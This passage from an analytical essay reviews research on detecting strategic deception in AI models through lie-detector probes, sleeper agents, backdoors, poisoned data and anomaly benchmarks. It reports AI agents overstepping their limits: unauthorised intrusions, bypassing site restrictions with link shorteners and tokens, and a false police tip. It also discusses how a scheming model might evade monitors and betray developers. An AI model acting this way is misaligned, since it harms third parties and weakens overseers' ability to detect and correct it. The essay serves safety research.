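2. These must include strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Developers can measure simpler misleading habits, such as flattery, and train them away, but a strategic deceiver might work to defeat those efforts.
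3. Whether an answer is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which the answer alone may not reveal.
4. The examples in existing tests often have a simpler explanation.

Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. Most people would probably accept the first three premises, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth, which the paper supports with three kinds of case.

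A model may respond to a planted trigger by reflex, without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice (unrelated to the Alice of the quirky models). It may have learned only to link her name with errors, without aiming to make her believe anything. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for instance by changing what Alice appears to know, and see whether the model adapts. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents.

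A model prompted to deceive may only be playing a role. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that an incident has occurred, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that it is, but also describes its own posture and expression, as if writing a novel. MASK would label this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

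Apollo's insider trading test has the same weakness because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classifies the test as spontaneous deception, so researchers disagree even about a widely used example.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. A researcher might label the answer "I am Qwen" a lie, because Gemini gives its real name in other contexts. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the new identity. When Gemini was instead told to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the identity once it was told that it could stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief, which would make the answer sincere.

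They considered whether Gemini was just following its system prompt, and rejected this because of the difference between the two versions. That difference doesn't seem decisive, because an obedient model might behave the same way. Permission to stop roleplaying cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't obviously cancel a statement about who the model is. "Lie" is a doubtful label under either explanation.

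### Five workarounds

Researchers could try to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes are false, instead of deception. Lies are easier to produce in an experiment, and a good lie detector could expose a strategically deceptive model if someone asked the model about its plans. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that researchers would still need to know what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know that its answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line spoken by a fictional character counts as a lie.

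If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that the example is deceptive. But labeling examples this way treats deception as honest whenever the model does not write down its intent. A detector could then score well by detecting explicit talk of deception while missing deception that the model leaves unstated. More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn to leave out anything incriminating.

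Model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a certain flaw, offer more control. Researchers could train a model to lie more often, to hold a known belief, or to hide its lies better. But training it to lie more may only make it say more false things by reflex. Training it on documents that assert a fact does not guarantee that it believes the fact, so researchers still have to check its beliefs with the same methods they would use for any other model, and this is harder if the model hides the belief well. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that also affect what a model does, because researchers could then verify them without asking the model.

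Researchers can also study deception that nobody arranged, especially in agents that use tools, because their actions can contradict what they say. There are more cases to study than there were in 2025. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments, hacked organisations or tried to mislead people. But real incidents have more possible explanations than designed tests, and a model that tampers with its tests may have learned a habit that training rewarded. Smith and colleagues still think such behaviour is worth detecting, whether or not it is strategic.

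Finally, researchers could train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether this had worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer would want to know before taking a step as costly as pausing a deployment because of a detector's warning.

They also suggest a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the model with the detector wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector is useful. However, current models may struggle to lie well without writing out their reasoning first, and an opponent that could read this reasoning would not need a detector.

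### Models trained to lie

Two studies from 2026 used some of these workarounds. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 model organisms that reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it when asked. One type believes the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender.

To check that the belief was real, the researchers used tasks where it would affect the output. For example, a model translating "I went to the bakery" into French has to choose between masculine and feminine endings. On these tasks, the models built on Qwen 3.6 assumed the intended gender 78% of the time.

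The table compares three lie detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies from the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
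| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Apollo's probe lost almost all its balanced accuracy on the trained models, but its AUROC of 0.75 was well above chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat.

Another AI model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison is unfair to the other detectors, because the researchers kept only lies for which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues call this circular because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model is lying, so every test consists of lies that at least one method can detect.

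They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier model organisms were based on, often claims to have hidden behaviours it was not trained to have. It did so 17.5% to 20% of the time when asked about four such behaviours. Its answers about itself are therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

### The largest test so far

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI obtained much better results four months later. They also set out to detect lies, partly in response to Smith and colleagues. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts, mostly built around falsehoods that anyone can identify from the conversation. For example, the model gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads activations from several layers and many tokens.

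The hardest tests used falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal. For eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe had to distinguish the model's false denials of its hidden goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. The probe's median was 0.908. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two replies, had a median of 0.913, so this test gives little reason to prefer the probe.

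The probe's median AUROC is still well above those Cooney and colleagues reported, perhaps because the training set was larger and the probes were more flexible. The test kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so the test is still circular, even though the probe did not see the reasoning.

In the mathematics model, denials labelled as deceptive may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, which looks like good evidence of a belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have the belief in mind when asked about it, in which case the denial is sincere and the probe is right not to flag it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers who attribute a poor score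 to the labels need an independent way to check those labels.

The eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers who ask about renting computer hardware, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied the goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the answers, no higher than its rate for honest answers. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that does not believe it has a hidden goal. They conclude that probing a model before deployment may reveal nothing if the harmful persona is not active at the time.

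The probes also did well on questions where Chinese models often repeat their government's position, with all four types of probe reaching AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Here another AI model judged whether each answer was false, which does not prove that the model giving the answer knew it was false. But the tested models sometimes answered the same set of questions truthfully, which makes it more likely that they knew.

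The AUROC reached 0.987 in tests on agents with a hidden side task. The researchers had instructed the agents to carry out that task, so here too it is unclear whether the agents were deceiving anyone or only following instructions.

### Does a label of "anomalous" avoid the problem?

A benchmark that only needs the labels "normal" and "anomalous" avoids most of these difficulties. Labelling Bob's prompts as anomalous doesn't require any claim about what the model wants or believes. The model that gives Alice wrong answers is behaving anomalously whether the behavior is planned or reflexive, as long as it uses a process that it doesn't use for other users. In the vault programs, the label depends only on whether the diamond is still there.

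The labels can still rest on an assumption about what happens inside the model. When Bob's rule gives the correct answer, the benchmark assumes that the model used the rule. Llama never learned the quirk on SciQ and hemisphere, yet its Bob prompts there counted as anomalous. Researchers can discover this by checking the model's answers to questions where Bob's rule gives a wrong answer, which is much easier than verifying a belief, but they have to assume that the model behaves the same way on the other questions.

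Roleplay causes a different difficulty. If the trusted set contains no fiction, a model writing dialogue for a dishonest character may well be using an unusual process, in which case flagging it is correct. Somebody then has to decide whether the output is harmful, which may require the same judgement about intentions that the benchmark avoided.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector will be one useful tool among several even if it only picks up general misbehaviour, from a "strong hope", that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. An anomaly detector can fulfil the weak hope even if nobody has settled what counts as a lie, but not the strong one, because an unusual process is not evidence of any particular belief.

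The objection applies fully when someone uses an anomaly benchmark as evidence about strategic deception. A detector that catches every planted trigger may have learned to recognise a side effect of the planting, as Anthropic suspects of its own probes. The trigger is correctly labelled an anomaly, but that doesn't make the example any more like a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

Anomaly detection has one advantage over probes if deception takes many forms. A probe can generalize only if different cases of deception have something in common inside the model, and Smith and colleagues expect at least the simpler kinds to have separate mechanisms. An anomaly detector only needs each mechanism to differ from trusted processing. Even this can fail in principle, and Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies, some of them deceptive.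 It would look up lies and honest answers in the same way, so neither a probe nor an anomaly detector could tell them apart.

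## Which setups resemble a model that deceives after deployment

To catch a deceptively aligned model, a detector would have to flag behaviour that may never have occurred before and whose trigger depends on what the model infers about its situation. A single miss may cause irreversible damage, and normal use of the model keeps changing. Each of the tests described so far reproduces only part of this threat.

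### The six cases side by side

The last row of the table describes the threat, and the other rows describe the tests that stand in for it.

| Case | Trusted set | Share of anomalies | Labels for the detector | Online or offline | Shift in normal inputs | Who picks the trigger | Bad behaviour trained in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement tampering (vault) | Easy programs that people can check | 10% of untrusted training data, 40% of scoring data | None, but measurements that disagree give a hint | Offline | Easy to hard | No trigger | No, the model only predicts measurements |
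| Quirky models | Normal answers to easy questions | Common | None | Both | Easy to hard, with new names | Researchers (a name) | Yes |
| Backdoored networks | Verified clean examples | 47% of CIFAR-10 test images | None, though labels set the threshold | Both | None in the image tests | Attacker | Yes |
| Poisoned data (SPECTRE) | None | At most 9% of one class | None, but the defender knows the poisoned share | Offline | None | Attacker | Yes |
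| Formal game | Examples from the suspect function | Half of all rounds | None | Online | None | A random draw | Yes, the attacker writes it in |
| Sleeper agents | None, only two contrasting answers | One of four kinds of prompt | None | Online | From a question about helpfulness to coding tasks | Researchers (the year) | Yes |
| Deceptive model in deployment | Training records, perhaps of an already deceptive model | Perhaps a handful in many millions | None | Online for the first bad act | Yes, and it continues | The model's own judgement | Not directly |

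The tests differ most from the threat in how common anomalies are. In most tests, at least several inputs per hundred are anomalous, and in some, nearly half are. This makes the scores less noisy but also gives an offline detector far more anomalies to learn from than a developer would have.

In other respects, different tests resemble a model that deceives after deployment. The vault programs and the quirky questions both include a real shift in normal inputs. Only the formal game offers any guarantee against an attacker who plans around the detector. The vault programs are the only case in which nobody trained the model to misbehave, but that is because the model never acts.

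Jenner and colleagues accept that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for the realistic case. They suggest building many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. This is sensible, but the difficulties can interact. A batch can help a detector cope with harder questions when anomalies are common, but the same detector may pick out hard questions instead of anomalies when anomalies are rare. It could pass separate tests for harder questions and rare anomalies and still fail when both occur together.

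### Misbehaviour with no earlier instance

In a poisoning attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave. Jenner and colleagues point out that the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave "zero-shot", meaning without having been trained on any examples of the bad behaviour.

The difference rules out some defences that do well on backdoors. Further training on trusted examples is a decent way to weaken a backdoor, because the model may forget a response that those examples never trigger. For a deceptive model, the trusted examples are ordinary training data, on which it already behaves well, so more training on them would not correct anything.

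Training on hundreds of poisoned examples may also make backdoor detection scores too optimistic. The repetition gives the model many chances to form a strong internal link between the trigger and the response, and a detector may be picking up that link. A model that realizes for the first time that it could misbehave undetected would not have this link.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two closer proxies. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually by automated search, until the model gives a wrong or unwanted answer. A reader of their post proposed a version for arithmetic, in which a search finds a string of text that makes the model answer 170 to any sum. The detector then has to distinguish prompts containing that string from sums whose answer really is 170. Nobody trained the model to respond to the string, so the behaviour is zero-shot in the relevant sense.

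A reply under the post agreed that the answer has an unusual cause, since it no longer depends on the sum, but noted a problem with scoring. If the string is attached to a sum that equals 170, the model may have done the addition as usual, so it is unclear how much the string affected the answer. If the sum equals something else, the anomaly is certain but probably easier to detect.

The other suggestion is broken spurious correlations. Suppose every boat in a classifier's training photographs is on water, and the classifier learns to rely on both the shape of the hull and the water. It may then label an empty lake "boat". On trusted photographs both features contributed to that label, but here only the water did, and a detector might notice the difference. A deceptive model has a similar structure. In training, pleasing its developers and serving its own ends lead to the same actions, and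 it betrays the developers when the two goals require different actions. However, the lake photograph separates the hull from the water by accident, whereas a deceptive model would be looking for an opportunity to betray its developers.

Some tests need no planted behaviour. Christiano gives examples where a language model produces the same output through different natural mechanisms. A character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector would get many examples of the first kind and have to flag the second. Jenner and colleagues think such tasks might be more realistic than backdoors, though they count them as trained behaviour too, since the model learned both mechanisms from its data. A researcher would also have to establish which mechanism produced each wrong answer,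 perhaps by asking the model the same question outside the story.

### A cue that depends on the model's judgement

In most of the tests, the cue is a specific feature of the input, such as a name, a year or a few altered pixels. The formal game draws the cue at random. For a deceptive model, the cue would be a conclusion that it is no longer in training, or that it could now succeed. It could reach that conclusion from different evidence each time, such as a recent date in a file on one occasion and a working payment page on another.

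This could make detection harder or easier. If the detector responds to the evidence, each occasion looks new and a batch of earlier cases helps little. If the model represents the conclusion in the same way each time, the variety of evidence doesn't matter to a detector that responds to the conclusion. The six cases don't show which is more likely. The closest is Keenan and colleagues' contextual backdoor, which required the model to recognise from a biography that the user was a software engineer. Activation-based detectors did worse on it than on simple triggers, while the researchers' own method did almost equally well on both. But the researchers had used thousands of examples to train the model to respond to this context.

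A model can badly misjudge its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that its targets were real.

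These cases show why a developer can't define the trusted set as "everything that happened in testing", although none of them involved a model waiting for a chance to misbehave. The developer's records would have wrongly classed these transcripts as simulations. A deceptive model would misbehave on inputs where it believes misbehaving is safe, and the developer has no list of those inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a related limitation of its analysis, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

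### Good behaviour with a strategic motive

The hardest assumption to defend is that the trusted set is trustworthy. If the model was already deceptive during training, people can check what it did but not why. For every good answer, the model works out the truth and also decides that this is a time to tell it. A detector fitted to those answers treats both steps as normal.

Christiano thinks a detector could still work. He imagines a model that learns to predict videos but wants to create as many paperclips as possible. In training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. In deployment, it gives deliberately wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both kinds of prediction, but the predictions vary for different reasons. In training, the model's beliefs about the videos vary while its decision to be honest stays fixed,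 whereas in deployment its strategy varies.

For example, suppose a model counts the cars in videos. In training, it believes three videos contain 2, 4 and 6 cars and reports those numbers, so its average report is 4. In deployment, it believes a video contains 7 cars but reports 1. Its belief should have moved the report 3 above the average, but the report is 3 below, so the difference of 6 must come from something that never varied in training. The detector does not have to identify this as a decision to lie. On this argument, it also doesn't matter if the model was honest in training for selfish reasons, as long as its decision to be honest was constant.

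David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center, argues in the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a scheming model may betray its developers for the same reason it has always acted, which is to best serve its long-term power. A narrow definition of the normal process will cause false alarms on unfamiliar tasks, while a broad one will cover the betrayal. Matolcsi never understood why the organisation expected there to be a workable definition that avoided both problems.

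One answer is that "it is pursuing its own goals" is incomplete because it leaves out why a particular action serves those goals. A fuller explanation of an attempted takeover would have to include the model's belief that it can succeed now, which would not be part of any explanation of its behaviour in training. This seems like the right standard for explanations, but a detector that works at that level of detail still has to be built. The methods in the six cases measure distances between activations or correlations between losses, and they can't be used to require a fuller explanation.

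The answer also fails if the model's strategy did vary in training. Matolcsi suggests that a deceptive model may already have been committing small acts of subversion that nobody noticed. The trusted set would then include cases where the model believed it could get away with something and decided to act, and the later betrayal would be a larger instance of the same process. The contamination tests by Keenan and colleagues support this, since only images with the attacker's own trigger did much harm to detection. Matolcsi suspects that no training set can be both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to exclude all misbehaviour.

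#### A second model as the standard

The Alignment Research Center has also worked on a simpler problem, safe distillation, which replaces the trusted set with a trusted model. The trusted model, T, is reliable but very slow, because it reasons at length. Developers train a faster model, U, to give the same answers, but worry that U might be deceptive. An anomaly is any input on which U does something T would not have done. This definition removes the question of what counts as normal and makes U's motives in training irrelevant. However, the detector must run about as fast as U, so it cannot run T and compare.

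In principle, U may contain enough information to predict T's answer, since both solve the same tasks, but Matolcsi doubts that anybody could find that information. If T were an exhaustive search of every line of play in chess, which would take astronomically long, and U were a strong chess program, the two would often choose the same move. To detect a deliberately bad move by U, a researcher would need to explain that agreement by matching parts of U's network to parts of the search, and Matolcsi can't imagine what those matches would be. Models that use search engines or consult people would be harder still, because the explanation would also have to cover how the search engines and people behave. Matolcsi concludes that even with a perfectly trusted slow model, researchers would still face the original problem of learning what is normal from examples.

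### Inputs unlike the training data

A deployed model constantly receives requests that its training did not cover, and most of these requests are harmless. Matolcsi doubts that a detector could flag tampering with the vault's cameras and still accept a harmless defence unlike any in training, such as a swarm of microscopic robots that shoots down a robber's swarm.

Others at the organisation agreed that such events would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, but concedes that the disagreement may not matter much until there is an algorithm to test. The results on quirky models offer some evidence about a much milder change, from easy questions to hard ones. The same detectors were almost perfect on some subjects and worse than chance on others.

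The organisation's proposed remedy uses the fact that half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond by locking a door. If a developer removes that step from the plan and predicts the result, the robber gets in and both cameras show an empty vault. If the AI instead lets the robber in and doctors both cameras, removing only the second camera's doctoring leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. A plan is suspect if leaving out some combination of its steps produces contradictory pictures. Redwood's probe for evidence of tampering relies on a similar regularity in the vault programs.

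Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but finds cases where it fails. If an AI tampers by hiring people to doctor the cameras, there is only one step to remove, and removing it leaves all the cameras accurate. An AI that protects each camera from a robber's tampering will wrongly appear to be tampering itself, because removing half of its protection leaves half of the cameras doctored. The organisation recognises that weakness and has no solution yet. The idea also applies only to tampering, and a model making an irreversible move may have no reason to change what the cameras show afterwards.

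A blunter proposal is to accept false alarms and flag everything outside a trusted set that is broad enough to keep them manageable. People can build such a set if they can verify, with enough effort, that nothing went wrong on a given input. The detector then doesn't have to distinguish harmless new inputs from harmful ones. This approach is most attractive for rare and severe failures, where a developer can justify many unnecessary checks.

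It is expensive, though, and the developer must keep extending the set as people find new uses for the model. Work that nobody can verify stays outside the set, and a capable model may be most useful for that work. Each addition may also include a subversive act that the checkers missed. A deceptive model could still misbehave on an input well inside the set, so the developer would need to compare mechanisms there too and would face the same doubts about motive.

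### Ten anomalies in a million inputs

False alarms become the main burden when misbehaviour is rare, as they do in card fraud detection. If a model misbehaves on ten requests in a million, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs will produce nine hits and about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours and would find about one real case per 1,100 flags.

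AUROC doesn't show this because it compares one anomaly with one normal input at a time, so the result doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. It also averages performance over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, while a developer with a million inputs can only use very low rates. For example, a limit of ten false alarms per million inputs is a rate of 0.001%.

The table shows how many of the ten anomalies a detector would catch on average, assuming normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width.

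| AUROC | Caught with 10,000 false alarms | Caught with 1,000 false alarms | Caught with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 8.4 |

The detector in the example would have an AUROC of about 0.995, better than most results on language models in the earlier sections. A small increase in AUROC, from 0.99 to 0.9999, would let a developer who can tolerate only ten false alarms catch most of the anomalies instead of missing most of them.

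Existing tests are also too small to measure such low rates. The CIFAR-10 test data for backdoor detectors has 5,000 clean images. If a detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would be about 0.06%, or 600 false alarms per million normal inputs. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 normal inputs with no false alarms, and those inputs would have to resemble what the model receives in use.

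Anthropic's search for more incidents like the four in its cybersecurity tests shows how large a real search can be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed each of the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. No human team could have reviewed that many transcripts.

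The first stage could be simple because the company knew what it was looking for. A model without internet access can't break into an outside system. An anomaly detector is supposed to work without knowing what to look for. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed the fourth incident, because it overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. The incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Detecting a deceptive model is harder still, because the reviewer might also be deceptive and might pass over a transcript when it recognises a real attempt at subversion.

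### One failure or many

Whether catching 90% of anomalies is enough depends on how much harm the other 10% can do. If a model commits ten bad acts and a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one. If one missed act is enough to cause a catastrophe, that detector will probably fail. But if the acts are minor and the developer only needs to learn that something is wrong, even a detector that catches 20% of them has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of the ten.

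Treating detections of separate bad acts as independent is optimistic, because one model's bad acts may share a method. If they do, the detector may catch nearly all of them or none, and testing on more inputs of the same kind would not show which.

Offline detection suits settings where failures repeat and people can correct them, as when a developer filters training data or reviews last month's transcripts. One confirmed case then provides a label that helps find similar ones. As with measurement tampering, the developer tolerates some early failures to learn from them. Christiano similarly proposes that developers respond to a flag by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. He notes that this requires someone who can supervise that input adequately once they know about it, which may not be possible if the task was beyond human judgement.

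The offline setting excludes a deceptive model's first serious act. Offline detection could still help before then if Matolcsi is right that such a model may already be carrying out small acts of subversion. Those acts would contaminate a trusted set, but they would also be repeated failures in data that a developer has time to study. If the model did nothing suspicious before its first serious act, the data would contain no such failures.

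### Which records could a developer have trusted?

A developer that wanted a trusted set for its newest model would probably start with its own evaluations and its staff's use of the model, since it controls both and keeps the transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows that trusting this data would have been unsafe. In these settings, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on one of its tools.

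Some of these actions went unnoticed for months. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. If the company had assembled a trusted set from its evaluations in August, it could have included that transcript as an example of normal behaviour. One odd transcript among millions would probably do little harm to a detector. The link shorteners are more worrying because several models used them, so a detector could have learned to treat their use as normal for Claude.

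Even a perfectly clean set might not have helped. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, with Claude working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Persistence also makes an agent useful. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 could not use a local government's map in the normal way, so it found working access tokens in a file that the site sends to every browser and queried the map's server directly. The same internal process may find another route when a web page fails to load. Querying the server was wrong because Claude lacked permission, and a detector that compares internal processes could easily miss that.

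These incidents don't show that Claude was deceptive. Its instructions for the task that led to the police tip didn't forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic thought, based on the transcript, that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact. The incidents test a weaker assumption, that developers can tell from their own records whether a model behaved acceptably. That assumption failed for actions that were visible in the transcripts. Confirming that a model behaved well for the right reasons would be much harder.

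The company then took a more direct approach than anomaly detection. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, it restricted what its web tools can do and built software to detect and block the kinds of behaviour it had found. This should help against repeats, but it is designed for behaviour that has already happened at least once.

### How much weight monitoring could bear

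Anthropic's August risk report gives an idea of what a developer would need monitoring to do. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in some situations, but calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if the hidden misalignment is pervasive. The safeguards include reviewing transcripts after the event, which roughly corresponds to low-stakes use of a detector, and blocking actions with classifiers as they happen, which roughly corresponds to high-stakes use.

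METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

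The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers did not test an anomaly detector, so their judgement concerns the monitoring Anthropic had in place. Still, an argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers would then have to rely on monitoring to a degree that the reviewers did not think was justified in August.
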